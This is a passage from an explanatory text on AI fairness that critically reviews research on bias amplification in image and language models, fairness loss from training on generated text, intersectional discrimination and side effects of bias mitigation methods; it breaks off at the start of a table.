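Even a comparison with the training data can mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured how far the share of women in each occupation was from 50% in the generated pictures and in the training images, then subtracted the second distance from the first. At first, the model seemed to amplify the bias by 12.57 percentage points on average.

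The images of engineers show what was wrong with this comparison. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated ones. However, women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned the person's gender, and only 10% in those whose captions didn't. The prompt didn't mention gender either, so the model had matched the proportion of women in the training images whose captions were most like the prompt.

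People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics included the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The same word can also refer to different roles. Many of the "presidents" in the training images run a company or a club, whereas the prompt for a president mostly produced images of heads of state.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the captions and the prompts more alike in several ways:

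| Comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because more than half of the captions state the person's gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that don't state it, the average was still low, at 2.05 points.

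The 4.35 points that remain with the ordinary prompts are harder to interpret. For two of the four prompts, the remainder was small enough to be due to chance. For "A portrait photo of", it was 8.72 points, which the researchers could not explain. The 4.35-point figure may also be too low, because they chose similar captions with a language model that may itself associate engineers with men. If it does, the training images selected this way would have included too few women, making the amplification look smaller than it was.

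This study is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly learned the links in its captions faithfully. Users can still see amplification. When they ask for an engineer, they get an image of a woman 10% of the time, although 25% of the model's training images of engineers showed women. The cause is the way people write captions, so Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble users' prompts.

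Other authors have overlooked this distinction. Smith and colleagues use the fall from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification, without mentioning that the effect disappears when the captions match the prompt. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the training data or the people who produced them. One study they cite, by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, compared pictures with real-world statistics. Roos and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether a model amplified the bias in its data.

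### Training on generated text

When a generator's output becomes training data, a small bias can grow from one model to the next. This can happen with text generators because people publish the generated text on the web, where developers collect text to train new models. The predictive policing simulation from Oakland had a similar but less direct feedback loop, through patrols and arrests.

Sampling alone could drive such a loop. Suppose each new model learns the previous model's output perfectly and writes at a temperature of 0.9. One round turns a 60/40 split into about 61/39, which hardly anyone would notice, but five rounds turn it into about 67/33. At a temperature of 1, the split would not drift in any particular direction, but rare kinds of text could still disappear by chance, since a model can't learn from examples the previous one didn't write. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described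 this loss in 2023 and called it model collapse. Later researchers found that keeping enough human-written text in the training data can prevent or weaken it.

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether unfairness grows too, and whether it does so before the model gets worse in other ways. They started from the small model they had fine-tuned on human biographies. In each round, the current model wrote a new set of biographies, and the researchers trained a model on them. In some runs they kept training the same model, and in others they restarted from an earlier one so that the effects of training would not accumulate. To write each biography, the model either continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real one or followed three complete examples, in both cases at a temperature of 0.9. For comparison, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies.

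In each cell below, the first number is the gap between women and men in recognising occupations, in percentage points. The second is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Extra rounds | Human text | Same model, continuations | Same model, examples | Restarted, continuations | Restarted, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
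| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 |

The study's strongest result is that the gap widened in the first round in all four settings with generated text but did not widen with human text. Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. For nurses, where the alternative answer was "physician", the same model's accuracy for men fell from 9 points below its accuracy for women to 43 points below as it kept training on its own continuations. For attorneys, where the alternative was "paralegal", its accuracy for women fell from about 21 points below its accuracy for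 men to 49 points below.

Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it comes before ordinary collapse, so it could serve as an early warning. The first round supports their argument, since the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points while the general score fell by at most 1.6 points. The restarted models also support it because they kept most of their general ability over five rounds.

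The later rounds fit the claim less well. When the same model kept learning from biographies written with examples, the gap peaked in round 2 and then shrank almost to where it began. By then, the model scored 24.6% on a test with four options per question, no better than guessing. A developer who watched only the gap would have thought this model was recovering. In the other continuously trained model, the general score had already fallen 2.6 points by round 2, when the gap was slightly smaller than in round 1.

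Four extra rounds of training on human biographies lowered the general score to 34.6%, about as much as four rounds on generated continuations did. Much of the loss from the continuations therefore probably came from training repeatedly on only short biographies, not from a model having written them. This weakens the claim about which kind of damage comes first, but it strengthens the case that generated text widened the gap, since human text lowered the general score by a similar amount without widening the gap.

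Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a sign that the model seemed to be improving. But they calculated it on each round's own training text. Generated text tends to be more predictable, so lower perplexity doesn't mean that the model got better at predicting human writing.

Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the score of the model trained on its own continuations doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one, the same model's score rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but fell to 55.6% by the last. The tables give no error bars, and results for some occupations changed sharply between rounds, so some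 of the change in the overall gap may be noise.

The model is also tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and the main test covers only gender and occupation. The effect might be weaker in larger models, or it might be stronger because they learn the patterns in generated text more thoroughly. Developers filter generated text and mix it with human writing, which these experiments did not do.

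Bias can also return to the training data through people. In a commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants copied a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They argue that such decisions end up in the text and feedback used to train later models, so bias compounds with each generation. The experiments support the claim that a model's bias can influence people's decisions, but the commentary cites no study that has followed the same bias from those decisions into a new model's training data.

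## Why is checking one attribute, such as race, not enough?

A model that treats two races alike can still discriminate by an attribute nobody checked, such as age or disability. It can also pass separate checks on race and sex but treat a group defined by both, such as Black women, badly. Checking each attribute separately can reveal the first problem but may miss the second, however many attributes are checked.

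### Attributes nobody checked

Suppose an employer's model selects 60% of applicants under 50 and 20% of those 50 or older, whatever their race. If half the applicants of each race are under 50, the model selects 40% of each race. The statistical parity difference is zero for race and 40 percentage points for age. Comparing selection rates by race can't reveal the age gap, because each race has the same mix of ages. If one race had a larger share of older applicants, part of the age gap would appear as a race gap, and an auditor could easily mistake the cause.

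Age and disability bias are realistic examples of what a check on race alone could miss. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Lippens and colleagues of experiments in which researchers sent employers matched job applications. Employers discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. A model trained on such decisions could learn the same biases. The paper also cites an experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards.

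Keita and colleagues found a gap that a check on race alone would have missed. They took 2,484 public résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same and changed only the name, title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and a few descriptive words. Five language models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

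The male versions got higher average estimates than the female versions in all ten pairings of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, and the same was true within every racial group. Differences between the races were less consistent across models. Because each racial group had equal numbers of women and men, comparing only the races would not have revealed the gender gap.

Some of that gap came from wording. The male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers used the same descriptive words in both versions of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the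 size of the gap may be out of date.

### Combinations nobody checked

Now take four equally large subgroups, with these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race X | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Race Y | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model selects 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so it passes both checks, but its selection rates for subgroups that combine race and sex differ by 60 percentage points.

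Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result. Here, the way people are divided into groups hides the unfairness, though nobody has to intend it. In the paper's example, a model accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Comparing true positive rates can also miss the problem. If the four groups are the same size and the true labels are unrelated to race and sex, this model's true positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

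A little algebra shows how much the two checks leave open. Let $a$ and $b$ be the selection rates for women and men of race X, and $c$ and $d$ the rates for women and men of race Y. With equal subgroups, passing on race means $a+b=c+d$, and passing on sex means $a+c=b+d$. Together these give

$$a = d, \qquad b = c$$

Opposite corners of the table must match, but $a$ and $b$ can differ by any amount. If women of race X do badly, men of race Y must do exactly as badly, so perfect gerrymandering requires a rather odd pattern. A model that treated Black women worst and white men best would fail at least one of the checks.

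Real checks tolerate small gaps, so disadvantages that are acceptable separately can add up to one that isn't. Suppose an auditor accepts any group whose selection rate is at least 80% of the best-treated group's. A model selects 50% of men and 40% of women of race X, and 40% of men and 32% of women of race Y. If these four groups are the same size, the model selects 45% of men and 36% of women overall, which just passes. It also selects 45% of race X and 36% of race Y, which passes too. But the selection rate for women of race Y is only 64% of the rate for men of race X, well below the auditor's threshold.

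*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows when single-attribute results limit the worst subgroup gap. It measures a gap as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so gaps add where ratios multiply. The worst subgroup gap is at most the sum of the single-attribute gaps if the attributes are unrelated to each other, both in the whole population and among people who get the same prediction. In the 20/80 table, race and sex are unrelated in the population but related among the people selected, where men make up 80% of race X and 20% of race Y. The limit is therefore not guaranteed to hold for that table.

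Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet these conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, the conditions can hold only if at most one of the attributes is related to the decision. If both were related to it, combining the selected and rejected people would link the two attributes in the population as a whole.

### The court case behind the idea

The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, which laid off the most recent hires first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs. The women argued that the seemingly neutral rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion.

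In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, Judge Wangelin (1976) ruled against the Black women who sued, holding that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, for years before 1964. He dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race case against the company, though the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. He also worried that protecting Black women as a class would lead to a new class for every possible combination of protected attributes.

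In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the article that introduced the term "intersectionality", Crenshaw (1989) objected that the court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men. Under those definitions, the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She also pointed out that courts treated combined claims inconsistently. A white man who complains of "reverse discrimination" is usually combining race and sex too, since the employer in question discriminates against neither white women nor Black men, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for that reason.

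The appeal judges upheld part of Wangelin's result for different reasons and sent part of the case back, according to their opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, on the legal database vLex. The opinion gives a slightly different history, in which the company employed one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. Crenshaw notes that other courts did accept that employment law protects Black women.

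Even when a court lets a plaintiff combine race and sex claims, small numbers can make discrimination hard to prove, as another of Crenshaw's cases shows. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman wanted to represent all the company's women, but the court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She then had to rely on figures for Black women alone. They had held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs, while white men held at least 70%. The court held that promoting just two Black women would have brought them up to the expected number, and that a shortfall of two was too small to prove discrimination.

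Wangelin's reasoning was cruder than a modern fairness check, because he considered whether General Motors had hired any women, not how their hiring rate compared with men's. But comparing those rates can also miss discrimination against Black women. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 40% of each group except Black women, of whom it hires none. A check on sex would detect a gap, since the hiring rate is 20% for women and 40% for men, but it would show only that women as a whole are hired less often. The employer could close that gap by hiring 80% of the white women and still no Black women.

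### Faces and résumés

The best-known evidence about AI is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ guessed gender from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's software misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men. It misclassified 22.4% of darker-skinned people and 3.2% of lighter-skinned people. The error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

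Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, describe these subgroup disparities as larger than the single-attribute ones added together. That is right, but the margin for IBM is small, since its gender and skin-tone gaps add up to 33.9 points and its subgroup gap was 34.4. *Gender Shades* is not an example of gerrymandering, because a check on gender or skin tone alone would have found a serious problem. However, that check would have missed how high the error rates were for women with darker skin.

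Publishing the subgroup figures seems to have helped. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the three named companies did improve most on the group for which the first audit had found their highest error rates.

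Hiring offers more direct evidence that the effect of race can depend on sex. The résumé-screening audit *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the scores that Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini gave to applicants of different races and genders. For a human resources job, one setting of Gemini scored Black men 6.4 points below the baseline but Black women 2.0 points above it. White men scored 1.6 points below and white women 1.8 above. Averaging the sexes puts Black applicants only about 2 points behind white ones, which hides how much lower Black men scored. For this job, the audit reports significant effects of gender and of the interaction between race and gender, but lists none for race alone.

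The interaction was significant in three cases, all with Gemini. Three models, two settings of each and three jobs make 18 possible cases. If the researchers tested them all, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Keita and colleagues cite a much larger study with similar results, in which An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores. Other studies that Keita and colleagues review found different patterns. One found a preference for white women's names, and another found interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates when the prompts included realistic detail. An auditor who decided in advance, based on theory or history, to look only at Black women would miss some of these gaps.

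### Combinations of features

The measure that Zhao and colleagues proposed in *Men Also Do Laundry* also covers combinations of picture labels, such as an activity and a place. A dataset can show more of one gender for each label separately but more of the other for the two labels together. In the imSitu photographs, more men than women are unloading something, and more men than women are indoors. But most of the people unloading something indoors are women, because the pictures tend to show men with packages outside and women with laundry or dishes inside.

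To see what models do with such pairs, Zhao and colleagues repeated some pictures until the groups were roughly balanced on every single label, then trained networks on them. They measured how far each group's share of a label, or of a combination of labels, moved between the training data and the predictions. The groups were women and men in COCO and imSitu, and people with different hair colours in CelebA. The table gives the average movement in percentage points:

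| Dataset | Single labels | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5.5 | 22.3 |
| imSitu | 1.3 | 18.0 |
| CelebA | 27.4 | 23.2 |

On two of the three datasets, combinations of labels moved far more than single labels, so balancing each label separately had not controlled how the models used the labels together. On the third, CelebA, combinations moved slightly less than single labels.

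The measure leaves out signs, so it is less clear that the models exaggerated the links. With signs kept, the averages over all labels and combinations are −16.3 points for COCO, −2.4 for imSitu and −8.4 for CelebA, so the models on the whole weakened the links in the data. Results for rare combinations also vary a lot by chance. If a combination appears in five pictures, one different prediction changes a group's share by 20 points, and without signs these chance changes never cancel out.

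The average movement from a person's group to the predicted labels, over all labels and combinations, was only 0.6 points or less on every dataset. This is the direction that matters for hiring or lending. One reason for the low figures may be that many of the people in COCO are small in the picture, which gives the network little information about their gender. The movement was larger in pictures where the person took up more space. A hiring model reads a file that is entirely about one person, so the low figures for photographs are weak evidence that the movement would also be small in hiring.

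### Do checks on race and sex catch most of the harm?

One could still argue that separate checks on race and sex are enough. The algebra above partly supports this, since a model that disadvantages one subgroup and favours its opposite can't pass both checks exactly. The classifiers tested in *Gender Shades* would have failed both. The salary gap that Keita and colleagues found appeared within every racial group, so a check on sex alone would have caught it.

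Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether making a model fair on one attribute at a time also makes it fair to subgroups defined by several attributes. They used four datasets covering crime in American communities, law students' bar exams, school performance and income. They trained models to equalise false positive rates between groups defined by one attribute at a time, then searched for the subgroup with the largest remaining gap, giving larger subgroups more weight. On three of the datasets, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained directly for subgroup fairness.

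On the law school data, the single-attribute models did almost as well, which may explain another result from the same source. In *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict who would pass the bar exam. Among people who passed, it predicted a pass for 96% of white men but only 77% of Black women. Most of this 19-point gap is probably a race gap and a sex gap that separate checks would each have found.

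Having few protected attributes does not guarantee that single-attribute checks are enough. The income data had only three, compared with four in the law school data, and still showed a wide difference between the two kinds of model. An auditor therefore has no simple way to know in advance whether single-attribute checks will be enough for a given dataset. Still, on every dataset except the one on school performance, reducing the single-attribute gaps also reduced the subgroup gaps, though by less.

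These experiments are limited because Kearns and colleagues measured everything on their training data. They also defined subgroups by weighted sums of protected attributes, so some of the gaps may concern people nobody would recognise as a group. But their search could also miss subgroups, so the true gaps may have been larger than those they found.

We also can't infer much from the small number of known failures. According to Němeček and colleagues, recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes, and an audit that reports only one figure for race and one for sex can't show a problem specific to a combination of the two.

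Wangelin's worry about Pandora's box is the better objection. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, many with hardly any members. Some limit is necessary, because every imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues limit the check to groups that can be described by protected attributes, which still leaves a great many. But race and sex alone produce only a handful of combinations. An auditor who has recorded both to check them separately already has the data to compare Black women with white men, and has no good reason to skip that comparison.

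## Can reducing bias on one attribute increase it on another?

Reducing bias on one attribute can increase it on another, because every person belongs to several groups at once. A lender that approves more women also changes its approval rate for each race, and the effect on the race gap depends on which women it approves.

Suppose a model selects people from four equally large subgroups. A developer who looks only at the gap between men and women lowers the rate for non-white men and raises the rate for white women:

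| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| Non-white men | 50% | 40% |
| White women | 50% | 60% |
| Non-white women | 40% | 40% |
| Gap between men and women | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and non-white people | 10 points | 20 points |

The sex gap has closed, but the race gap has doubled. The model selects as many people as before, and non-white women, who had the lowest selection rate, are selected no more often. Researchers call this bias spillover, meaning a change in bias on one attribute caused by mitigating bias on another. Spillover can also reduce bias.

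The developer could have closed the sex gap in other ways. Lowering both groups of men by 5 points and raising both groups of women by 5 would have left the race gap at 10. Lowering white men to 50% and raising non-white women to 50% would have closed both gaps. To see why the choice matters, let $a$ and $d$ be the rates for white men and non-white women, and $b$ and $c$ the rates for non-white men and white women. Then

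$$\text{sex gap} = \frac{a+b-c-d}{2}, \qquad \text{race gap} = \frac{a+c-b-d}{2}, \qquad \text{sex gap} + \text{race gap} = a-d$$

If a method changes nothing for white men or non-white women, the sum of the sex gap and the race gap stays the same, so every point it cuts from the sex gap is added to the race gap.

### Eleven methods on five datasets

Chen and colleagues measured how often reducing bias on one attribute increases it on another. They used five standard datasets: one each on income, reoffending and credit card default, and two on the use of medical care, from different years. The protected attributes were sex and age in the credit card data and sex and race in the others. They trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network.

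They then applied eleven mitigation methods to one attribute at a time and measured how the gap on the other attribute changed, using SPD, AOD and EOD. Ten targets, four models and three measures made 120 scenarios for each method. They ran each scenario 20 times, with a new random split into training and test data for each run.

| Method | What it does | Other gap grew | Grew with a large, significant effect |
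|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to some combinations of group and label | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Adjusts feature values but keeps each group's internal ranking | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Trains the model towards a fairness goal | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Trains the model to hide the group from its predictions | 64.2% | 40.0% |
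| Prejudice Remover | Adds an unfairness penalty to the loss | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | Changes some outputs, with calculated probabilities | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Does the same using calibrated scores | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| Reject Option Classification | Decides close calls in favour of the unprivileged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic people to balance groups and labels | 88.3% | 63.3% |
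| MAAT | Combines a model built for accuracy with one built for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| FairMask | Replaces the protected attribute with a guess from other features | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

The 57.5% is less alarming than it looks, because chance alone could produce a similar share. Almost any change to a model will shift the gap on the other attribute a little, and if the shifts were random, about half would widen it. The share could be somewhat higher than half because Chen and colleagues ignore the sign of each gap, so when a gap is already close to zero, a shift in either direction can widen it.

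The 29.1% is much better evidence of harm, because a scenario counted only if it passed a significance test and had a Cliff's delta of at least 0.428. When every run with mitigation is paired with every run without it, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the mitigated run has the wider gap, minus the share in which it has the narrower gap. At 0.428, the mitigated run has the wider gap in about 71% of pairs. By a rough calculation, a method with no real side effect would reach that level in about 1 in 100 scenarios.

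The average for all eleven methods also describes few of them well, because their results were sharply split. Five had large harmful effects in 40% to 69% of scenarios, while another five had them in fewer than 5%, not far above what chance would produce. A developer who uses reweighting faces much less risk of such harm than one who uses Fair-SMOTE.

"Large" here describes how consistent an effect is, not how many people it affects. A gap that grew from 2.0 to 2.5 points in every run would count as a large effect. Chen and colleagues don't give the share of scenarios in which the other gap shrank with a large effect, so their figures can't show whether harm outweighs help. In more than 70% of scenarios, Equalized Odds Processing and MAAT did not widen the other gap, so they probably narrowed it in some.

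### Why some methods do more harm

Reject Option Classification makes much the same adjustment as the developer in the worked case. When the target is sex, it approves the women and rejects the men among people whose scores are near the cut-off. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these people are non-white men and white women, since each has one privileged and one unprivileged characteristic. The method would then reject non-white men and approve white women, which would widen the race gap.

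Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records to the training data until the groups of one attribute are balanced, which can leave the groups of the other attribute less balanced than before. For the Meta Fair Classifier, the explanation is that a goal set for one attribute may conflict with fairness on another. All three explanations are plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't support them with results for each subgroup.

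They also looked for a cause in the data. If every man in a dataset were white and every woman non-white, closing the sex gap would close the race gap too. They therefore expected less harm where the privileged values of the two attributes tend to go together:

| Dataset | Correlation between the attributes | Other gap grew when targeting sex | Other gap grew when targeting race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
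| Income | 0.101 | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.068 | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Medical care, 2015 | −0.015 | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Medical care, 2016 | −0.016 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Credit card default | −0.069 | 84.1% | 76.5% |

Across the ten targets, harm tended to be less frequent when the correlation between the attributes was higher, as expected. The rank correlation is −0.64, which is statistically significant.

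This evidence only weakly supports the explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, all five correlations lie between −0.069 and 0.101, so the two attributes are almost unrelated in every dataset. The two medical datasets have practically the same correlation, yet harm was much more common in one than in the other. The pattern also depends heavily on the credit card data. Without them, the rank correlation for the remaining eight targets is only about −0.29, which could easily be chance.

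Differences this small should hardly matter anyway. If the correlation in the worked case were 0.1 instead of 0, both gaps would start at 11 points, and closing the sex gap through the same two subgroups would still double the race gap to 22 points. Strong correlations probably matter, but these datasets can't show it.

### Methods with almost no side effects

The split between methods suggests that developers can avoid most harmful spillover by choosing well, and a newer comparison supports this. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, tested seven methods on the same five datasets, with six kinds of model. In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage change in the gap on the targeted attribute, and the second is the change on the other attribute. A negative number is an improvement:

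| Method | SPD (targeted, other) | AOD (targeted, other) | EOD (targeted, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6, +97.2 | −12.9, +92.7 | −29.3, +49.6 |
| FairGenerate | −10.6, +110.5 | −32.9, +95.5 | −43.4, +37.5 |
| LTDD | −29.2, −1.5 | −9.8, −0.2 | −3.1, −0.9 |
| FairMask | −24.4, −0.8 | −41.2, +3.5 | −41.3, +2.6 |
| MirrorFair | −50.9, −1.5 | −51.9, −1.0 | −42.0, −3.9 |
| CoT-Phi | −57.4, −0.9 | −54.6, +0.1 | −40.6, −0.2 |
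| CoT-Opt | −46.9, −0.4 | −58.1, +0.3 | −51.0, +0.1 |

Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both add synthetic people, roughly doubled the other attribute's gap in selection rates. The other five methods changed the other attribute's gaps by less than 5% on average, on every measure. Some of these five were also among the most effective at reducing the gap they targeted, so a method can greatly reduce bias on one attribute without much effect on another.

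The last two methods in the table are versions of Xiao and colleagues' correlation tuning, which changes the recorded group of some people in the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid their loans. If the developer relabels 20 of the men who repaid as women, the data show that 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 women repaid. Both rates are now half, so sex no longer predicts repayment. CoT-Phi relabels exactly enough people to bring the correlation to zero. CoT-Opt searches for the number that gives the best mix of accuracy and fairness, since other features may still act as proxies for sex.

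The low spillover makes sense, because relabelling changes only the column for sex. Each person's race, income and repayment record stay the same, so the link between race and repayment does too. Adding synthetic people, by contrast, changes the links between all the columns.

However, averages can hide side effects, because a rise in one scenario can cancel a fall in another. FairMask's average effect on the other attribute was at most 3.5%, yet Chen and colleagues found that it widened the gap on that attribute with a large effect in 18.3% of scenarios. The low averages therefore show that these methods have no general tendency to harm the other attribute, but they may still harm it on a particular dataset.

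Percentages can also make a small change look dramatic. Many of the gaps were only a few points wide before mitigation, and a gap that grows from 2 points to 4 has grown by 100%. But Fair-SMOTE did badly in both studies, by two different measures, so the case against it is fairly strong.

### Language models and stereotypes

Correlation tuning requires a separate column for each attribute, which a language model doesn't have. The model learns about gender, race and religion from the same sentences, so a change aimed at one may affect the others.

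Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four mitigation techniques to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of them, logit steering and activation patching, find the direction in a model's internal activity that separates, for example, "He is" from "She is". While the model runs, they subtract the part of the activity that lies along that direction, logit steering in one layer and activation patching in five. If the directions for gender and religion overlap, subtracting one removes part of the other. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's parameters, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

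The researchers aimed each technique at gender, race, religion or profession and then tested the model on all four. The test was StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with a stereotyped continuation, one that goes against the stereotype and an unrelated one. It produces two scores. The language score, LMS, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful continuation a higher probability than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A third score combines them:

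$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6% of cases. It got significantly worse on the other categories in 31.5% of the tests.

The second figure overstates bias spillover, because the combined score also falls when a model gets worse at language. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If its language score drops to 80 and its stereotype score stays at 60, the combined score falls to 64. Two of the averages suggest that this happened often. The combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points when the techniques targeted profession and by 3.20 when they targeted race. If bias had moved from race to profession, the two numbers would probably differ more. A general loss of language ability would explain why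 they are nearly the same.

Three of the four techniques also usually failed to lower the stereotype score they targeted. They lowered it in only 35% to 45% of runs, while BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5%. When a technique fails on its target, a worse result on another attribute can't be explained as a tradeoff for reducing the targeted bias.

Some of the spillover seems to be real. When Chand and colleagues looked at stereotype scores alone, they found many cases in which the targeted score fell and another rose. They also found helpful spillovers. The three largest came from BiasEdit, but in one of these the language score fell by more than 20%. Religion had both the most helpful and the most harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues think that models associate religion with ethnicity, gender roles and professions. But they also point out that the test has few examples about religion. There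 are only 78, so one changed preference moves the score by 1.3 points.

More precise edits can also have mixed effects. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of the language model Gemma-2-9B, then had it match 41 professions with a race, a gender or a level of education. They measured race and gender bias as the distance from an equal split between the groups, and education bias as the distance from US labour statistics.

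One edit aimed at education reduced bias on education by 31% and on gender by 4%, but increased it on race by 3%. Another edit with the same target reduced bias on gender by 9.7% and on race by 9.4%, but increased it on education by 75.5%. After this edit, the model answered "Bachelor's" for almost any profession. A developer who checked only race and gender would have thought this edit was a success.

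### Language models and unanswerable questions

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) report the clearest case of harm in a language model. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, they trained three models to avoid gender bias and tested them on nine attributes using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no other information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

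The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained on 3,847 gender questions and kept another 961 for testing. The training included no questions about the other attributes.

Accuracy then rose on every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So there seemed to be only helpful spillover. The results for physical appearance look quite different once the ambiguous and clear questions are separated:

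| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
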